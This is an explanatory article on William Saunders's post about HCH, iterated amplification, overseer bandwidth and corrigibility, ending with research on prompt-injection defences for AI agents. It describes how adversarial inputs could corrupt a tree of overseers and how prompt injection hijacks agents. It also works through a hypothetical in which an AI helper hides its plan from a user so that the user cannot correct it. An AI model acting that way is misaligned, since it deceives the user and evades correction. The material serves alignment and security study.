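# William Saunders's "HCH is not just Mechanical Turk" and the bandwidth of the overseer

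## HCH and the question of what makes it safe

"HCH is not just Mechanical Turk" is a short post by the AI safety researcher William Saunders, published on the AI Alignment Forum on 9 February 2019. It is about HCH, an idealised model of a person who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, which researchers use to reason about a proposed way of training very capable AI. Saunders argued that picturing HCH as a crowd of well-meaning hired workers, each handling one small question, gives an incomplete reason to think it safe. The picture leaves out the people who would work out beforehand how the workers should divide up questions, and Saunders thought this design work, if done right, is what could keep the system safe as it grows.

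The title refers to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where academic researchers collect data for their studies (Gureckis 2021, *Mechanical Turk*).

### A person and a tree of copies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described HCH in a post of 29 January 2016 titled "Humans consulting HCH", which Pace's reference entry *Humans Consulting HCH* credits as the first description. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano presented HCH as the best way he then knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

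Arithmetic shows how HCH works. It is the easiest non-trivial case in *Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk from Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can break thinking into small pieces. Suppose Hugh is asked "What is 47 × 36?" and prefers not to do long multiplication. He asks one copy of himself for 40 × 36 and another for 7 × 36. The first copy asks two more copies for 40 × 30 and 40 × 6, adds their answers of 1,200 and 240, and returns 1,440. The second asks two more for 7 × 30 and 7 × 6, adds 210 and 42, and returns 252. Hugh adds the two results and answers 1,692. Seven Hughs took part, none did anything harder than a simple multiplication or addition, and the one who worked out 7 × 6 never saw the original question.

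Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a programming tutorial, builds a small version of HCH with a language model in place of Hugh, the human, and a setting for depth. At depth 0 the model answers the question directly. At depth 1 it first collects answers to subquestions and reads them as background, and at depth 2 the subquestions get subquestions of their own. HCH follows the same recipe with no limit on depth. In the tutorial's basic version, the model sees each subquestion without the question it is meant to help answer, and the tutorial leaves adding that context as an exercise for the reader.

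With multiplication, the only way to combine the answers is to add them, so Hugh's character hardly matters. For most questions worth asking, combining the answers requires judgment. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a tree for comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The top question splits into usefulness, total cost, and a search for risks. Cost splits again into construction, maintenance, effects on the landscape, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. Somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable and how much different passengers count, and such decisions arise at many points in the tree, wherever answers are combined.

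The person at each of those points is the overseer. Ought calls the rule the overseer follows, written down or not, the "human policy". It maps what the overseer can currently see to what they do next, such as asking a particular subquestion. The same policy operates at every point in the tree, so a flaw in it can do harm at each one.

### From the tree to a trained model

Nobody could run HCH. Even a truncated version quickly becomes impractically large. If every overseer asks two subquestions, a tree twenty levels deep has more than a million people at the bottom. Iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification or IDA, is a training scheme that aims to get the benefit of a huge tree while building only a small one.

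Christiano and colleagues describe it with a human expert H and a machine-learning model X. They write $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$ for H working together with several copies of X. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help. X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number, and then writes a final answer.
2. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers, learning to go straight from one to the other without the intermediate steps.
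3. H starts again with the improved X as assistant.

(In practice a second model learns to imitate H's choices, so that the human need not sit through every question.)

At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively alone. H can still answer some easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. Copies of X can then answer easy questions for H, which lets H answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too. The answers X learns from keep improving because H with several copies of X stays somewhat more capable than X alone.

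The connection with HCH comes from imagining that the copying step is perfect. After one round X behaves like H. After two it behaves like H assisted by copies of H, and each further round adds a level to the tree. Carry on forever and the process settles, if it settles at all, on something that another round would leave unchanged:

$$\text{HCH} = \operatorname{Amplify}^H(\text{HCH}).$$

This restates Christiano's definition in symbols. It is also why Saunders's 2019 post treats HCH as a model of what iterated amplification could do in the limit of infinite computing power. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders used the same reasoning to bound what the scheme could accomplish, by considering what an overseer could do if it delegated to copies of itself.

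How close real training comes to this limit is an empirical question, and the original evidence is modest. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64. X learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, depending on the task, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program played the part of H, and Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the experiments don't address whether people can usefully split up interesting real-world tasks. Some researchers never believed the scheme would get far. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), doubts that any of these algorithms would work very well, though he wants to keep Christiano's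 underlying idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of.

### Two questions about safety

Saunders's 2019 post splits the question of whether iterated amplification is safe into two parts. The first is whether HCH is safe. The second is whether, if HCH is safe, a system trained by iterated amplification will approximate it in a way that is also safe.

The second question needs a separate answer because training discards the tree. X is trained on questions and final answers, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it may end up solving a task in a totally different way from the decomposition the human used. They count this as a strength, since working through a problem piece by piece is often wasteful. It also means that checking every step in the tree would not check the model. In its talk, Ought therefore expects the copying step to need adversarial training (a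 deliberate search for inputs on which the model fails) and tools for inspecting the model's internals, in addition to imitation.

From the beginning, Christiano had distinguished ideal HCH from versions that could be built. For a prediction algorithm P, his 2016 post defines HCH$^P$ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH$^P$. This system can be no more capable than P, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect what the human wants.

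A commenter on Saunders's 2018 post made much the same distinction as the later two-part question, calling the parts "target" and "hitting the target". The commenter liked iterated amplification as progress on the target, but thought failure to hit it was the most likely reason people would one day have to give up on building aligned AI. So even a complete answer to Saunders's first question would leave much of the danger in place. The first question is still the one to settle early, because faithfully copying an unsafe HCH would not help.

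"Safe" also has a limited meaning here. The aim is an agent that tries to do what its overseer would want and is about as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. According to Saunders's 2018 post, which gives his understanding of Christiano's view, Christiano does not claim that the agent will never misunderstand its user's values or take a catastrophic action. Nor does he claim that it will be able to solve every problem that a human can, or to design its successors safely.

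### Corrigible people and corrigible groups

Christiano and Saunders use the word "corrigible" for the property they hope to preserve. Many researchers use it narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off or modify it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), for instance, applies it to goals that "allow changes requested through designated channels". Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses it much more broadly, for an agent that helps its users find out whether they built the right AI and fix their mistakes. Such an agent keeps them informed and spares them unpleasant surprises. It also helps them make better decisions and acquire resources, leaves them in effective control of those resources, and helps ensure that their AI systems keep doing all this.

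The definition does not require the agent to know the user's wishes perfectly, and Christiano's optimism depends on that. An agent with only a rough idea of what its user wants can still tell that the user would like it to understand better and does not want to be lied to. It will accept correction and even look for it. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

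Christiano applies the argument to groups too. As amplification combines agents into larger groups, their effective values may drift, but unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility, the group will keep trying to notice and manage it. As in mathematical induction, if the first agent is corrigible and combining corrigible agents always yields a corrigible group, then every later system is corrigible. He called this account "still not quite right and not at all formal".

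The weak point is the inference that the group is safe because its members are. Saunders's 2018 post gives an example of how it can fail. An overseer faces the question "What action does the user want me to take?" and splits it into two: "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Saunders objects that this seemingly sensible split yields an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, and the approximation may be wrong in ways that matter.

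Suppose the user has some savings and wants advice. The first helper studies the available information and reports, in good faith, that the user cares most about income in old age. The second helper takes this as given and finds the plan that maximises that income, which happens to lock the money away for thirty years. The overseer passes the plan on. Each member was honest and helpful about their own question, and nobody tried to seize control. Yet the user, who also wanted to buy a house, now has less control over the money, because the first helper's uncertainty never reached the second and nobody had the job of asking whether the user would object. Whether the user stayed in control depended on how the questions fitted together, which no single helper could see.

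An overseer who knew about this trap could avoid it, perhaps by adding a third subquestion about what the user would want to hear before anything irreversible happens. But Saunders concluded in 2018 that splitting tasks corrigibly requires an understanding of AI safety concepts, which a kind and conscientious worker may not have. Christiano's induction may well hold for overseers who split questions in the right way, but the safety of the whole system then depends on knowing what that way is and getting every overseer to follow it. One of Ought's open problems is what instructions people would have to follow for the system to remain corrigible at extremely large scale. Another question in the talk is whether all careful starting points would lead to much the same place, or whether the outcome would depend chaotically on the starting point.

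In the earlier of his two posts, dated 17 April 2018, Saunders asks how much an overseer may read. He coined the terms "high-bandwidth" for overseers who may look at as much as time allows and "low-bandwidth" for those who may look only at small inputs from a fixed list, and he already observed that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. In the February 2019 post, he doesn't use those terms in the main text and asks where the safety of HCH would come from. He also adds a comparison of three versions of the overseer: the hired worker, the lookup table, and a worker who follows a manual.

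## Three ways to fill the human's place

The definition of HCH puts a human at every node of the tree but specifies almost nothing else about that human. In his 2019 post, Saunders described three ways to fill that place and asked where the tree's safety would come from in each.

### Bob, the table and the manual

In the scenario Saunders called Mechanical Turk, the human is Bob, a worker hired online. Bob receives a question of reasonable length in plain language, thinks about it briefly, sends subquestions to other hired workers, and turns their replies into an answer. Apart from those replies, he sees only his own question. The case for safety is that Bob means well and thinks with ordinary human concepts, and that somebody could monitor the workers' messages because they are in natural language. A defender would say that these features keep the reasoning within the range that people actually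 use, so the answers are more likely to reflect human values and less likely to misread them in some bizarre way. The defender still has to show that the whole tree of workers will be corrigible if Bob is.

In the Lookup Table scenario, a table replaces Bob. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers, who write down 100 million queries that they claim capture all human reasoning. Beside each query they write the subquestions to ask and simple code that combines the answers. When a query arrives, a program finds the matching row, sends out the subquestions, and runs the code on the answers. Nobody reads anything while the system runs. A table has no intentions, so the case for safety depends on whether Alice's team wrote rules that amount to corrigible reasoning. To support that case, the team could point to its knowledge of AI safety, proofs about the system's properties, and demonstrations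 of the system.

Writing the table would be a big but not absurd job. At a minute per row, a hundred people each working 2,000 hours a year would need a little over eight years. The larger assumption is that 100 million queries are enough, which Saunders did not argue for.

Bob returns in the Overseer's Manual scenario. Alice's team has run many experiments in which people like Bob split up tasks, and has written a manual on how to do this corrigibly. Bob studies the manual and applies its rules, and the team monitors the quality of his work. He reads and answers questions much as the hired worker did, but Saunders attributed the safety to the team's preparations, which include modelling what Bob will do after reading the manual. Bob is in effect a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too large to write down.

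Saunders compared this to translation. Nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, and if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, there would still be ten million billion sentences. Yet people can learn to translate whichever sentence they are given.

The analogy also shows what Alice's team gives up by using Bob. Anyone can inspect a row of a table, but a translator's skill is partly impossible to put into words, so an examiner can only test some sentences and infer the rest. Saunders also listed proofs among the grounds for trusting the manual scenario, but a proof about a tree of Bobs would need a premise about how Bob behaves, and that premise would have to come from experiments.

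### The missing requester

Saunders called the Mechanical Turk scenario incomplete. He granted that a system with people in it might be safer than a computation without them, but found it hard to trust that such a system could keep growing without at some point handing control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computational process. Christiano had described one way this might happen by accident. A large group favours whatever patterns of thought and behaviour spread well through it, and these patterns might become powerful agents with aims of their own, though no member chose them. When a commenter asked Saunders whether the appeal to human-like reasoning was incorrect, he replied that it was insufficient. It might contribute something, but somebody still had to explain why the computation as a whole would be safe.

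Real crowd work makes the gap easier to see. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) draws on her own years on the platform to describe a marketplace where "requesters" posted small tasks such as surveys and content moderation, and approved workers did them, usually for low pay. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* also lists image tagging and transcription, and gives 30 September 2026 as the date on which Amazon would close the platform for good. In this kind of work, the requester decides beforehand how to divide the job and what to do with the results, so a worker tagging a photograph doesn't need to consider either.

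HCH has no requester, apart from the person who asks the first question. Every Bob has to be both worker and requester, because he writes tasks for other workers and draws a conclusion from their answers. Picturing HCH as a crowd of workers therefore leaves out the planning that a requester does in ordinary crowdsourcing. Alice's team does that planning in advance, for every question the system might face.

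The team's training and monitoring matter for the same reason. A supervisor in the manual scenario can check Bob's work against rules the team has tested, whereas someone reading the messages in the Mechanical Turk scenario could judge them only by a general sense of what looks reasonable. Saunders left open how much of this preparation a safe system would need.

### Two reasonable questions

Christiano had already given an example where looking reasonable is not enough. In it, the worker asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?", and so produces incorrigible behaviour by accident. These are the two questions that led the well-meaning advisers to lock a saver's money away.

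A wrong guess about values can also give a helper a reason to withhold information from the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first helper reports that the saver cares only about income in old age, when there is an even chance that the saver also wants to buy a house. Locking the money away scores 100 for retirement income, and keeping it accessible scores 70. If the second helper explains the plan, there is a 50% chance that the saver will object and choose the accessible option, so explaining scores 85 on average. Saying nothing scores 100, so it is the best choice by the values written into the question.

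Saunders proposed much the same mechanism when he and others discussed the example with Christiano in 2018. A system that maximises an approximation of someone's values scores lower on that approximation if the person finds out and corrects it. He asked whether a better model of the user, or a milder form of optimisation, would make the second question acceptable. Christiano thought neither would make the system reliably corrigible, and that the question was a bad one to ask.

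He suggested asking instead, given a best guess about the user's values, "what should I do?" This wording makes it explicit that the values are a guess, so learning more about them is worth something. In the same example, suppose that for a saver who wants a house, locking the money away is worth only 10 and keeping it accessible is worth 80. Without asking, locking it away is then worth 55 on average and keeping it accessible is worth 75. Asking the saver before choosing is worth 90, so the helper asks.

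Christiano warned that, besides allowing for uncertainty, the worker must keep in mind that the values are supposed to be the user's. If a worker plans backwards from a goal and arrives at a step like stopping a meddlesome human from interfering, the worker should recognise that the step is bad. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. The wording confused even Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the scheme, who had assumed that the description of the user's values would already include uncertainty. He guessed that more than 80% of readers had misunderstood the passage.

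The example strongly supports Saunders's complaint about the Mechanical Turk scenario. Christiano agreed with him that avoiding this mistake takes more than good sense. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it today, but his real hope was for a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause incorrigibility. He also expected humans who had received appropriate advice to avoid the mistake, which is close to saying that they need a manual.

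But Alice's team can only put what it knows into a manual, and in 2018 the inventor of the scheme could not state the rule. The Alice scenarios show where the missing knowledge would go but don't supply it.

### What planning ahead gives up

Dai raised a different difficulty in a comment on the 2019 post. He argued that the table and the manual lose something that had originally made people optimistic about Christiano's approach, so they are not simply stronger versions of the same idea. He cited Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

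Dewey had compared two lines of research. "Highly reliable agent design", from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aimed at a complete, principled theory of how an agent should reason and make decisions. "Learning to reason from humans" would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey, who based his view of the second approach heavily on Christiano's writing, was roughly 75% confident that this kind of work was more promising than MIRI's. He expected such a system to cope better with unanticipated problems, because a very harmful decision would have to come out of a series of steps that people endorse, and because people bring rules of thumb and sanity checks to the parts of reasoning that nobody has formalised. A formal theory works only if researchers notice and solve every critical problem before they build the system.

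Dai asked whether the table brings that requirement back. If Alice's team writes all the rules and Bob merely unpacks them, the system is only as good as the team's foresight.

Saunders agreed "to some extent". Anyone using a table would need some way, possibly a resource-intensive one, of resolving every mistake. The manual scenario is a little more forgiving, since Bob can spot a typo in a question and answer what the writer meant, where the table might fail. But he has little opportunity to notice anything if he may read only very small inputs. Saunders also thought that a table's size could make up for some of its rigidity. The team could automatically add a version of every question with harmless typos, and could write 1,000 different sanity-check questions to flag possible problems. He expected the theory that MIRI was looking for to be much smaller than the table, so the table could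 carry far more redundancy. He concluded that the task might be easier than MIRI's but would still be tricky, because the team would need processes that could correct any failure in the reasoning.

This answers only part of Dai's objection. Typo variants protect against variations that somebody can describe beforehand, but not against conceptual errors. If the row for "What should I do for this user?" contains Christiano's two bad subquestions, every misspelt copy of the row will contain them too. A sanity check might catch the problem, perhaps by asking whether the user would object on learning of the plan, but somebody on Alice's team has to think of that check.

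Dewey's argument has a gap in the same place, though. People would readily endorse each of the two subquestions, and the harm appears only when one follows the other. A person who reviewed the whole chain might notice the harm, but nobody in HCH sees the whole chain. Dewey called his arguments on this point "pretty loose" and noted that researchers had done little work on the subject.

Saunders had conceded the core of Dai's objection a year earlier. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* he wrote that when the overseer reads only small inputs, it is no longer accurate to say that the AI learns to reason from humans. Instead, humans work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns that explicit reasoning. He therefore thought Dewey's reasons for optimism supported only overseers who can read freely. He also warned against finding the scheme plausible by imagining ordinary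 helpers with time to read, and then adding Christiano's confidence, which was in the version with tightly restricted overseers.

In the 2019 scenarios, it would be a similar mistake to take comfort from both Bob's common sense and Alice's proofs at once. Bob's common sense helps only where he is free to depart from the manual, and once he departs from it, the team's predictions no longer hold.

One commenter on the 2018 post found the contrast between human and explicit reasoning messy, since people who work through a maths problem in steps are reasoning both explicitly and as humans. Someone replied that the difference is indeed one of degree, and that intuitions about what a large group of people can do become less reliable as each person sees less information.

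Another commenter, on the 2019 post, thought that the table and the manual both sounded like "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, in which programmers write a machine's rules by hand. If so, HCH has not done much to explain what a well-aligned AI should be aiming at, because the hard part is now writing the rules. Saunders replied that HCH might make it easier to specify an aligned hand-written system. He added that this was hard to argue rigorously without an actual specification, which he would want to produce along the way.

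Planning ahead works better against a third worry, that errors would build up as in a game of telephone because each worker understands words slightly differently. Saunders answered that a manual can include definitions and examples of how to interpret questions, and that the people writing a table can coordinate among themselves. But in a later debate about whether HCH would fail in the ways bureaucracies do, one participant observed that bosses and legislators never manage to write instructions that cover every odd situation, so the people below them have a good deal of discretion. Bob would presumably find similar gaps in his manual and have to use his own judgement in the unusual cases that Alice's team had not thought of.

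### A free parameter

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular digest of research, gave the most economical reading of it. HCH has a free parameter, he wrote, namely the human policy. If π stands for that policy, the equation for HCH becomes

$$\text{HCH}_\pi = \operatorname{Amplify}^{\pi}(\text{HCH}_\pi),$$

and every choice of π gives a different system. Bob's untutored habits are one choice, Alice's table is another, and Bob's behaviour after he has studied the manual is a third. "Is HCH safe?" then has no answer until somebody says which π they mean.

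Shah put trained overseers between the other two and judged them "distinctly more likely to be safe" than an untrained worker. He strongly agreed that improving the human policy could make a system significantly safer, especially with HCH and iterated amplification, which depend on good human overseers at least at the beginning. Both he and Saunders relied on argument, and neither cited an experiment comparing trained overseers with untrained ones.

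The policy need not belong to one person. In the debate about bureaucracies, another participant took the human in HCH to be a team of hand-picked people with carefully selected tools and access to a lot of data, and doubted that such a team would overlook the precautions that critics expected it to miss. A critic could be right about Bob without contradicting this, because the two would be talking about different trees.

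## How limiting what each overseer reads could block attacks

An argument, threat or trick might make an overseer in the tree stop cooperating, however carefully the overseers are chosen and trained. Christiano calls any input that does this an attack, whether or not anybody designed it. As a defence, he proposes limiting how much of the input each overseer may look at.

### One bad copy among many

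In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day for each input, takes requests in ordinary language, and can read any reply from the people they delegate to. The job mainly requires them to try to be helpful.

When overseers can read anything they are sent, an attack can enter the system and spread. Suppose the system has to assess a business proposal with a long appendix, and page 31 contains a misleading philosophical argument that persuades whoever reads it to sabotage the work. The overseer who receives page 31 repeats the argument in their answer. The overseer above reads that answer, is persuaded too, and puts the argument into new subquestions, which carry it to branches of the tree that never received the appendix. Saunders also mentions blackmail and "human adversarial examples", inputs that exploit some quirk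 in how people perceive or think.

A copy can also go wrong by chance. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If $n$ copies each work for a day, and each fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one bad copy is 0.1% among a thousand copies, 63% among a million, and 99.3% among five million. A two-way tree of twenty levels has about two million overseers, so its chance is 88%. If corruption spreads, one bad copy may be enough to compromise the whole tree.

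Voting can deal with this kind of failure. Christiano suggested that three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals to approve. In the best case, the group goes wrong only if at least two of the three are bad, which has probability $3p^2-2p^3$, or about three in a trillion. Real deliberation would do worse, because honest copies give different good answers and have to recognise that one another's are good. Still, Christiano thought this "reliability amplification" was probably possible.

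But the calculation assumes that copies fail on different occasions, and copies of one person share that person's weaknesses. If an argument reliably turns Christiano into a saboteur, showing it to ten copies of him produces ten saboteurs who will vote the same way. Voting can even make matters worse. If an input turns each copy 90% of the time, it turns a majority of three 97% of the time. The formula for $n$ copies doesn't apply here either, because the copies tend to fail together when they receive such an input, and an adversary can make sure they receive it. Christiano therefore treated security amplification, building a group that is harder to attack than its members, as a separate problem.

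### A short list of permitted inputs

The low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a finite permitted set, whether they are the original question or answers to subquestions. The overseer can pass anything larger to other copies without looking at it.

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he wasn't sure where in between attacks would begin. Saunders read these as sizes for the set of permitted inputs and converted them into more familiar units:

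| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

Most of these figures are correct when rounded down. Six pixels allow 16⁶, or about 17 million, images, and a seventh would exceed 10⁸. The upper figure for letters is off by one, since 21 letters still give only about 5 × 10²⁹ strings. The row for typical English is more doubtful. It implies about 2.6 bits of information per word, which is equivalent to always narrowing the next word down to six equally likely candidates. At 8 bits per word, the range would be 3 to 12 words instead of 10 to 38.

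The conversions may also make the limit look tighter than Christiano intended. He described an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Such a list can include a fairly long sentence and leave out most five-letter strings, which are gibberish. The restriction is still drastic. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 15 minutes reads 3,750 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length.

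A table can replace a low-bandwidth overseer because the set of inputs is finite. Someone could show the person every permitted input, record each response, and then look up responses in the table. If every copy of the person starts fresh and responds only to what it sees, the tree behaves the same with the table as with the person. Saunders drew a practical test from this: anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth humans could. In the Lookup Table scenario, Alice's team writes 10⁸ rows, the same number Christiano gave.

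Unaided people may not be clever enough to work out good responses for the whole table. A commenter on the 2018 post suggested having a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth overseer, since the tree would then run only briefly and on few inputs. For example, a tree of 10²⁰ overseers might probably suffer a security failure, while one of 10¹⁵ probably would not and would still be large enough for the job. If failures were independent, a failure rate of one in 10¹⁸ per overseer would match this example, because the smaller tree would fail 0.1% of the time and the larger one almost always. An objection in the discussion was that a corrupted tree might hide the attack in its design and so corrupt the people who check it.

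### Understanding a sentence without reading it

Overseers who can read so little at a time need some way to work on long inputs. Christiano's procedure for this is meta-execution. Agents exchange messages, which are short pieces of text that use pointers to other messages or agents in place of anything longer. An agent can open a pointer, start a new agent, send a message and read the reply, or give an answer and stop. Replies also contain pointers, so an agent can receive a long answer without having to read all of it. Each message read or sent uses one operation from a budget, which an agent has to share with its helpers.

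To see how this might block an attack, Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose the system has to decide whether to phone Ann and receives the message "Ann is not playing solitaire". With capital letters for pointers, the work might go like this:

1. The top agent sees "Given message M, should we phone Ann?" It leaves M closed and asks a helper what M asserts.
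2. The helper has M split into words and gives each word to a different agent, who sees only that word and answers questions about it.
3. From their answers, the helpers build the description "X has property Y".
4. An agent who opens Y sees "does not have property Z". Another opens Z and sees "is currently doing W". A third opens W and sees "playing the game V", and only an agent who opens V sees "solitaire".
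5. The top agent asks whether somebody with property Y would be free to talk, and its helpers work out the answer from the same pieces.

The system now has a representation of the sentence that it can use, and no agent has seen the dangerous phrase.

The same approach must also handle words the overseer doesn't know. In a 2018 chat summarised in Saunders's *Amplification Discussion Notes* (2018), Andreas Stuhlmüller asked how the system would handle the command "Gyre a farbled bleg". Christiano proposed asking what the command means, then what each word means and which idioms and grammatical constructions the command contains. The answer for "gyre" would be a large tree of properties, such as what kinds of things gyre and why someone might want it done. Helpers would build the tree by looking up definitions, or by proposing some and checking them against examples of the word in use. Most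 of the tree would be irrelevant to the command, so the procedure takes a lot of work.

An agent might still produce the dangerous phrase on its own, for instance while wording a reply. Christiano answered that agents can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular unusual phrase. The phrase will still come up occasionally in a large computation, but at different times in different copies, so voting can deal with these failures. Meta-execution would thus turn a failure that an attacker can trigger at will into the kind that reliability amplification handles.

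Splitting a text into words gives no protection against an unreasonably persuasive argument, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is good. Christiano hoped that agents could judge it in the abstract, by asking whether conclusion X follows from premises A and B without reading all three in full. He worried about an argument that convinces its reader, and also convinces anyone who examines an abstract account of how the reader was convinced, and so on without end, so that no number of rounds of amplification would stop it. But he found it hard to construct a plausible example, and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack.

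### Why smaller questions might be safer

Behind meta-execution is a more general argument, which needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagined picking a question at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that comes up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ draws has about 100. Complexity roughly indicates how much searching it would take to find a question.

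Let $k^A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and $k^0$ the complexity of the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to split. Christiano hoped that $k^A$ is greater than $k^0$. If so, a group can split any input as complex as an attack into pieces less complex than $k^A$, which are safe by definition. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Groups made of such groups would be even harder to attack, and so on, until no one could feasibly find an attack.

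All this depends on subquestions being simpler than the questions they come from. Half the time, Christiano's random procedure draws a question and then picks one of its subquestions. Suppose that each question has $N$ subquestions and that the subquestion $Q'$ can arise from any of the questions $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$ The procedure reaches $Q'$ by drawing one of these parents, choosing to go down a level (probability ½), and picking $Q'$ from the $N$ available. Other routes may lead to $Q'$ as well, so

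$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

If the actual parent Q accounts for at most $1/(2N)$ of that sum, $Q'$ is more probable than Q and therefore simpler. With 16 subquestions per question, this limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

The question "When did E happen?", where E is a pointer to some event, easily meets the condition because it could come from countless parent questions, such as "Was E a cause of the Great Depression?" or "Was E a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If 64 equally likely parents lead to it, it is at least one bit simpler than any of them. A subquestion that quotes its parent in full discards nothing, so the formula allows it to be up to 5 bits more complex than its parent. Splitting a question therefore doesn't protect an overseer who copies a suspicious argument into every subquestion, but it may protect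 one who passes a pointer to the argument instead.

The foundational questions still have to be safe, and Christiano thought people could test this directly. Somebody who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, allowing for holidays. At that rate, 10⁸ queries would take 500 person-years. But Christiano suspected that testers who actively looked for attacks would find them between 10 and 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the work to between six months and 50 years for one person. Even with a 1,000-fold improvement, the equivalent of 10³⁰ random queries would take 5 × 10²¹ person-years. The overseer he had in mind was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues had briefed on every known problem. He would have been surprised if testers found an attack that worked on somebody that careful, and if they did, he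 expected to be able to strengthen the overseer against it.

By this estimate, testing 10⁸ queries looks feasible, but finding no corrupted responses would not rule out attacks. Random sampling repeats some queries and misses others, so a particular attack with a 1 in 10⁸ chance of appearing in each draw has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws. Testers could avoid this by working through a fixed list, but they would still have to recognise corrupted responses.

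Christiano wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use" for the measure, and expected that somebody could improve on it. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions so that even a small set of subquestions could have come from a great many possible parent questions, and so would reveal little about its origin. The argument also assumes that a group of corrigible agents is corrigible, which the example of the saver's two advisers had already put in doubt. In a note added later to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but, without giving a reason, that it was now clear "meta-execution on its own can't work".

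### Defences against prompt injection

Security researchers have since built systems with a similar structure to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails or bug reports that an agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "dual LLM" design, in which a privileged language model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it under a name, which the privileged model then uses without seeing the address. The name works like a pointer in meta-execution. The similarity is structural, as these designs grew out of computer security. They also leave the quarantined model, which reads everything, open to corruption by an attack, whereas Christiano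 wanted no overseer to read everything.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, showed that a planner that handles only names can complete only tasks for which the same steps work whatever the data contain. This excludes a request like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". Their system, FIDES, therefore also lets a quarantined model report on hidden text in a fixed format. FIDES labels data by how far the system can trust them, and blocks risky actions that depend on untrusted data. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks. Hiding text was not enough by itself, because attacks got through when the rules were switched off.

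The closest match to a low-bandwidth overseer is the privileged model in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), which receives only numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list fixed in advance. In a shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, so a review can produce only 121 different messages. This reduced successful attacks from 31.7% of the tested purchases to zero, with no loss of performance. A calendar agent did equally well. For an agent that fixes software bugs, successful attacks fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs it fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of the natural-language description in a bug report. The defence also doesn't block false information, so a dishonest reviewer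 can still push the scores up or down.

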